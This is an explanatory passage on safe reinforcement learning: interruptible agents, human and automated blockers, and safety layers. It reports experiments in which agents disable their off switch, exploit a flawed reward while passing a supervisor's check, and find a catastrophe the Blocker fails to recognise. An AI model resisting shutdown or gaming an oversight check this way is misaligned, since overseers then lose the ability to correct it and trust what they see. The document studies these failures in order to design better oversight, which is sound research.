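Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong had already found this difference between algorithms in *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016). They studied interruptions that temporarily replace the agent's policy with a fixed one, such as standing still. These interruptions affect ordinary Sarsa's estimates of what each action is worth, but not those of Q-learning or a modified algorithm called Safe Sarsa. Agents that use Q-learning or Safe Sarsa therefore have no incentive to prevent them. Langlois and Everitt extend the result for Q-learning to any override, including one that depends on the whole policy.

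Ignoring overrides has a drawback, as experiments in two small grid worlds showed. In one, the agent could disable its off switch. In the other, it could drink whisky for a small reward, after which many of its moves became random. Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left the switch alone but drank the whisky. Empirical Sarsa and the evolution strategy avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. The random moves after drinking are overrides too, so an algorithm that ignores being switched off also ignores the effect of the whisky.

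A designer can get the right behaviour in both cases by recording a different kind of action in each. If the algorithm records the agent's intended move, the whisky's effect becomes part of how the environment responds, and Q-learning learns to avoid the whisky. On the lawn, recording the intended move would lower the value of "cross" from 10 to 1, and the robot would take the road. This technique can't model a supervisor who judges the whole policy, because the override then depends on more than what the agent does in the current state.

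### A flawed reward that stays visible

Langlois and Everitt also tested the four learners on a reward with a known flaw. The agent chooses whether to do a task in a simulation or in reality, and one time in ten the environment sends it to the other place. In both places it earns an extra point by exploiting the flaw instead of doing the task:

| | Does the task | Exploits the flaw |
|---|---|---|
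| Simulation | 0 | 1 |
| Reality | 2 | 3 |

Whenever the agent enters the real task, a supervisor first runs its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the real task and the agent gets −3. The researchers trained each algorithm 100 times, and every run of a given algorithm ended with the same policy. The average rewards below follow from the experiment's rules.

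| Learner | Preferred place | Outcome there | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and virtual Sarsa | Reality | The supervisor aborts the task | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw, with no supervisor | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategy | Reality | Passes the check and exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

An agent that did the intended task would average a reward of 1.8. The evolution strategy earns more because it maximises the reward it was given, which does not match that task.

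Langlois and Everitt consider Q-learning and virtual Sarsa arguably preferable here, although they earn the least reward. Their agents keep trying to exploit the flaw in the reward and the supervisor keeps stopping them, which makes it obvious that the reward needs repair. The agent trained with the evolution strategy scores high and triggers no interventions, so the supervisor has no reason to suspect a problem.

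The argument depends on someone noticing the interventions and fixing the reward, since an agent whose real task is always aborted does no useful work. The evidence is also limited to very small environments, and the convergence proofs cover only algorithms that store their values in a table. Still, for an overseer reading an intervention log, a fall in interventions is more reassuring if the learner ignores overrides than if it has an incentive to avoid them.

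### People who block actions during training

Someone has to decide which actions to override, and early in training an agent makes far too many mistakes for a person to watch for long. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017), in *Trial without Error*, tried to automate the job after a few hours. Their method had three stages:

1. A person watches the agent play a slowed-down video game, blocks any catastrophic action and substitutes a safe one. The agent receives a penalty for each blocked action.
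2. A classifier, which the researchers call the Blocker, learns to imitate the person's decisions.
3. The Blocker takes over, and the agent trains at full speed for another 12 to 24 hours.

Nothing in a video game is really catastrophic, so the researchers chose an outcome to count as a catastrophe in each of three Atari games. In Pong the agent must not move its paddle near the bottom of the screen, and in Space Invaders it must not shoot its own defences. In both games, agents with oversight learned to play well without causing any catastrophes, while agents without oversight caused more than ten thousand.

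In Road Runner, the agent must not lose a life on the first level. The Blocker reduced deaths from 5 to 0.1 per thousand frames but couldn't eliminate them. The game's reward is misspecified because an agent that dies at the right moment repeats the easy first level and collects more points than it would on the second. An early version of the Blocker prevented most deaths for 16 million frames. Then the agent found a way to die that the classifier didn't recognise, and the death rate rose almost to what it was without oversight. The researchers spent 20 minutes correcting mistakes in the classifier's 20,000 training examples and retrained it, which cut the death rate by a factor of 20.

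Penalizing the agent without blocking its actions was less effective. In Pong and Road Runner, the penalty exceeded anything the agent could gain in an episode, but the agent never entirely stopped causing catastrophes. The Pong agent seems to have forgotten the danger after avoiding it for a while. Even an agent that had mastered the game with the Blocker in place still attempted a forbidden move about once in 80 episodes while it was still learning. The attempts stopped when the researchers turned off both learning and randomness.

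The human labour required is the time per decision, multiplied by the number of observations per catastrophe and the number of catastrophes needed to train the classifier. For Pong this comes to

$$0.8 \text{ s} \times 166 \times 120 \approx 4.4 \text{ hours}$$

Collecting 120 examples of catastrophes takes little human time when the agent is untrained, because it attempts one every 166 observations. Once it has learned to avoid them, it attempts one in about 100,000, and collecting the same number of examples would take 110 days. Saunders and colleagues estimate that Montezuma's Revenge would require at least a year of human labour, since an agent may need 100 million frames just to reach all the ledges it could fall from. They suggest calling the person only when the agent approaches danger or an unfamiliar state, but then the program that decides when to call must never miss a new hazard.

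### Recording the proposed or the executed action

Most learning algorithms store a record of each step, with the state, the action, the reward and the next state. If a heater's policy proposes 4.2 kW and the layer reduces this to 3 kW, the designer has four options, which Krasowski and colleagues set out:

| What the algorithm learns from | In the example |
|---|---|
| Proposed action | 4.2 kW, with the reward that 3 kW earned |
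| Proposed action and a penalty | 4.2 kW, with that reward minus a penalty |
| Executed action | 3 kW, with the reward it earned |
| Both actions | One record for 3 kW and a penalised one for 4.2 kW |

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends using the executed action to train the *critic*, the part of the algorithm that estimates how good each action is. Otherwise, when the agent proposes 4.2 kW and the layer reduces it to 3 kW, the critic learns to associate 4.2 kW with results that 3 kW produced. Kushwaha and Biron (2026), in *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, prefer the proposed action. Their critic estimates what happens if the agent proposes 4.2 kW while the layer is on, which is the choice the agent faces. These estimates become wrong if someone removes or changes the layer. The proof by Oh and colleagues that a perfect layer does not reduce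 long-run return also requires the same layer in training and in use.

Whether an agent should learn from the action it proposed or the one that was executed also depends on the algorithm. PPO learns from the actions of its current policy, so Krasowski and colleagues expect the proposed action to suit it better. Q-learning can learn from actions that something else chose, so the executed action is a more natural fit. A system can also use both. In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the policy learns from proposed actions, while a separate model of the environment learns from executed ones because it has to predict what happens.

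Markgraf and colleagues compared two complete designs on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a drone, steering around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. One design treats the safety layer as part of the environment and records the proposed action. The other treats it as the last step of the policy, records the executed action, and calculates how changing the proposed action would change the executed one. In theory, both have the same best achievable return.

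The results depended on the algorithm. With an algorithm whose policy always gives the same action in the same state, recording the proposed action worked better on every task except the pendulum, where recording the executed action was slightly better. Several runs that recorded the executed action failed to converge. If the heater's proposal falls from 4.2 to 4.1 kW, the layer still executes 3 kW, so the calculated effect of the change is zero and the policy doesn't improve. Extra training terms solved this problem, and recording the executed action then matched or beat recording the proposed one, but it needed 3 to 12 times as much computing time. With another algorithm, which picks actions at random from learned probabilities, the two designs were equivalent.

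### Penalising interventions

Recording the proposed action can also stall learning. Because of action aliasing, an accurate critic gives every proposal above the 3 kW limit the same value. If the best setting is 2 kW, an agent that proposes 4.2 kW has no indication that it should go lower. A penalty on the distance between the proposed action $a$ and the executed action $\tilde a$ provides one:

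$$r' = r - w\,\lVert a - \tilde a \rVert^2$$

With a weight $w$ of 0.3, the penalty is 0.43 points for proposing 4.2 kW, 0.08 for 3.5 kW and zero for 3 kW. The agent therefore moves its proposals towards the 3 kW limit, and below that limit the ordinary reward can guide the agent to 2 kW.

Kushwaha and Biron tested such a penalty on a cart that has to balance a pole. They used SAC, one of the algorithms from the energy market, and ran each version ten times.

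| Critic learns from | Penalty | Stalled runs |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed action | No | 4 of 10 |
| Proposed action | Yes | 0 of 10 |
| Executed action | Yes | 1 of 10 |

Stalled runs without the penalty scored between 8 and 32 points, and successful ones scored about 136. In one stalled run, the layer mapped 55 per cent of the possible proposals to a single action, and the critic's values hardly differed across the whole range. The difference between zero stalled runs and one is too small to show that recording the proposed action is better. On most of the other tasks, recording either action gave nearly the same results, but recording the executed action made training about six times slower.

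Markgraf and colleagues found that penalties clearly improved the algorithm with random actions on the pendulum and the drone, but made it slightly worse at steering around obstacles. The shortest safe route there runs close to the obstacles, so a penalty may push the agent too far from them. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) leaves the reward unchanged and adds a training term that pulls the policy's proposed actions towards the executed ones.

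The size of the penalty also affects how much the agent relies on the layer. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues trained drone agents behind the layer with four different weights, then tested them with and without it:

| Penalty weight | Score with the layer | Score without it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 213 | 11 |
| 1 | 214 | 31 |
| 10 | 211 | 211 |
| 100 | 202 | 202 |

With a small penalty, the agent could rely on the safety layer for much of the flying, and it could barely fly without it. A penalty weight of 10 lowered the score by about 3 points with the layer on and usually preserved the agent's performance with the layer off, although the scores varied widely. Agents still broke limits without the layer at every weight, so a larger penalty didn't make the layer safe to remove.

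Penalizing interventions also gives the agent a reason to avoid them, which can undo the advantage that Langlois and Everitt see in learners that ignore overrides. This is harmless if the layer enforces a simple limit, such as 3 kW, because the agent can avoid the penalty only by staying within the limit. It is riskier if the layer is a fallible auditor meant to catch the agent exploiting a faulty reward, because any exploit the auditor misses still earns reward, as in Road Runner.
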